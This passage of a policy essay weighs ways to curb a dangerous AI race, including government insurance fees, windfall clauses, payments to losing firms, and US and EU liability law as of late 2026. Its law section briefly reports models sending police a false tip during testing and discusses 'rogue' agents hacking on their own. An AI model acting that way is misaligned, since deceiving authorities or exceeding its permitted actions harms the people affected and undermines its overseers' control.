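Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adapts the idea to AI by requiring developers to buy insurance from the government, at a fee that depends on how dangerous they are. To set the fee, the government would survey experts, including the developers' own. It would pay experts more for answers that turned out to be more common than the group had predicted, which is meant to ensure that they earn the most by answering honestly.

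The rate charged per percentage point of added risk matters as much as the estimate of that risk. In the two-firm example, a shortcut that adds a 0.1 percent risk but raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points is worth $49 billion to a firm. At a rate of $40 billion per point, the firm would pay $4 billion and take the shortcut. The rate would have to be $490 billion per point to deter it. In Gan's model, keeping three laboratories at the pace of the common rule would require a rate of about $320 billion per point.

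A government could instead charge for the full harm, at $11 trillion per point. Neither firm could pay for even a tenth of a point, so the charge would effectively ban both shortcuts.

### Making defeat cheaper

The other approach is to reduce the winner's prize, rather than charging firms for the danger they create, so that they have less reason to cut corners on safety. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to give away a large part of any enormous profits. They mainly wanted to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. Bova and colleagues added the clause to the model from *Racing to the Precipice* to test whether it would also make the race safer. If the winner has to give away most of the prize, a firm loses less when another firm wins, which has the same effect as lower enmity.

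When two firms have an enmity of 0.5, a maximum capability of 2 and full knowledge of each other's capabilities, the average risk of disaster is 23 percent if neither promises to give away any of the prize. If both promise all of it to good causes, neither has any reason to skimp on safety and the risk falls to zero. Both gain from this promise if they value the donation at least about 60 percent as much as keeping the prize. With five firms, the risk without the promise is 45 percent, and each firm gains even if it values the donation only a third as much as keeping the prize.

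Bova and colleagues also consider firms that sign after they know who is ahead. Suppose the frontrunner can keep its lead only with a safety level of 0.6 or lower, which gives it at most a 60 percent chance of surviving to collect the prize. If it values donated money at 60 percent of money it keeps, committing to give away 53 percent of the prize is enough to make full safety its best choice. Its expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.79, so even the frontrunner has reason to sign.

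These gains are large because the race in the model is very dangerous. In the two-firm example the risk is only 2 percent, and the promise looks much worse. If the firms did not care about the good causes, the winner's promised donation would have to reach $421 billion before both became careful. Since each firm wins half the time, the promise would cost each firm $211 billion on average and save it $20 billion. The firms would sign only if each valued a donated dollar at about 45 cents.

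Paying the loser would be much cheaper. If the firms agreed beforehand that the winner would pay the loser $205 billion, the winner would end up with $1,045 billion and the loser with $955 billion, and neither would cut safety. Each firm is as likely to receive the payment as to make it, so the agreement would cost nothing on average, and each would gain $19.9 billion. The firms could get much the same result by swapping shares until each owned a little over 40 percent of the other.

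A firm with a 90 percent chance of winning would refuse, because on average it would pay $164 billion more than it received. Firms would therefore need to agree before one of them had a clear lead. Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals who share profits usually do so to raise prices.

A company can also promise to help a rival win safely. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI first, and to assist it. But the company making such a promise decides for itself whether the rival is careful enough.

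The winner may not keep its word. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. Money would also do little to reassure people who race because they fear what a rival would do with AGI, as Musk feared what Google would do with it. They would need guarantees that limit how the winner could use the system.

### Measuring risk, and escaping the bill

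All the charges depend on estimates of the danger, which vary widely. Friedman notes that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction above 50 percent, far higher than most experts do. Setting a charge also requires estimating how much one company's decision adds to the total danger, which is even harder. A commentary from the research institute LawAI replies that every policy for reducing AI risk rests on some estimate of it, whether or not anyone states it.

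The two-firm example suggests that rough estimates of the danger might be enough. If the government charged for the full harm, it could underestimate the danger of the original shortcut by a factor of 250 and still deter both firms. For the shortcut with a 0.1 percent risk, it could underestimate the danger by a factor of about 20, but in either case the charge would fail if the government missed the danger completely.

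Overestimates do damage too, because AI's benefits are also partly shared. Suppose a faster launch adds a 0.01 percent risk, which costs the world $110 billion on average, but would be worth $50 billion to the firm and $500 billion to everyone else. A firm that has to pay $110 billion won't launch faster, although the world would be better off if it did. Barnett's argument about shared benefits applies here, and a fair charge would have to subtract them. The original shortcut is much easier to judge, since only public benefits of nearly $11 trillion, almost a tenth of the world's annual output, could justify it.

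Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could also hurt the people it is supposed to protect, if the extra safety is worth less to them than the rise in what they pay to insure against injury.

Companies could also try to avoid paying. Weil warns in *The limits of liability* that AI development may move to countries with weaker laws, and that a victim may collect nothing from a foreign developer with no property in the victim's country. Treaties under which countries enforce each other's court judgments would help. A charge on selling AI services in a large market would be harder to escape than a charge on developing them there. Concealment is a greater threat to near-miss damages, because the companies that would have to pay are often the first to know about a near miss.

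If only one firm in the example has to pay the charge, only that firm becomes careful, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 1.99 to 1 percent. The careful firm's expected value falls by about $40 billion, to $940.5 billion, while its rival's rises by $59 billion. Everyone outside the two firms would accept that trade, but a government might not if it regards the careless firm as belonging to an enemy.

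Liability is even weaker against governments. Most can refuse to be sued, and Weil notes that officials respond to political incentives more than to damages. If a state took over its AI laboratories, the threat of lawsuits would largely disappear. Between states, making defeat less harmful is more promising than liability. In Roussel and colleagues' model, halving the winner's advantage greatly reduced how harmful losing control had to be before evenly matched states would pause together. They would still need to believe each other's promises without a court to enforce them.

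### The law in late 2026

The Trump administration says it prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that making AI's creators liable was the best way to guarantee safety. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a false tip during testing, the White House's AI task force warned companies to report such incidents and repair the harm.

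It is unclear what a victim could win. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Weil told reporters that agents might do things that would be crimes for a person, yet "no one could be liable under current law." Courts have few precedents for dividing responsibility between the company that built a model and the one that used it, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, however, a court let a product liability case against a chatbot's developer proceed (UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* discusses it).

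Several proposals in Congress would make suing easier, and they differ in how careless a developer has to be.

| Proposal | When a developer would have to pay |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act, Durbin and Hawley (September 2025) | When its system causes harm as a defective product |
| Trump America AI Act, discussion draft (March 2026) | When it breaches a duty to prevent foreseeable harm |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill (autumn 2026) | When it fails to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills |
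| CLAIM Act, Trahan's draft (October 2026) | When its system causes harm, even if it took reasonable care |

Trahan's draft comes closest to making developers pay for the harm they cause. It would make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hawley and Murphy's bill would add criminal penalties for both developers and users. When Hawley described the plan at a Senate hearing, most of the other Republicans worried about falling behind China (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). In September, senators were also negotiating a wider bill that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). That bill would also let the government block unsafe models while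 overriding state AI laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Other proposals would reduce what developers owe. Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" if it had published safety reports and not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Quartz (2026) reports that these harms include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill would shield developers where the gap between private and shared costs is widest. It might not protect the two firms in the example, because a jury could well decide that knowingly taking a 1 percent risk of catastrophe was reckless.

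Experts told Fortune in April that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would require safety plans and incident reports and make developers liable for certain harms to children. A federal policy framework that The Fulcrum describes would also shield developers from liability when someone else misuses their tools, and it recommends that Congress avoid open-ended liability.

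Some states have considered giving legal protection to developers that pass a private audit. California's SB 813 would have offered a shield from lawsuits, but it failed in 2026. Connecticut passed a weaker version that year, in which certification helps a company in court but doesn't fully protect it. Weil objects that a full shield gives a company reason to do only what earns the certificate.

The European Union has gone further towards liability without fault. Under a directive adopted in 2024, its member states have until December 9, 2026 to extend strict product liability to software, including AI. Victims must still show that the product was defective and caused their injury, but a court can presume either when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property but leaves out most business losses, so a company would usually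 need another basis to claim for systems wrecked by a rogue agent. The European Commission also proposed a law to help victims of AI prove negligence, but withdrew it in 2025.
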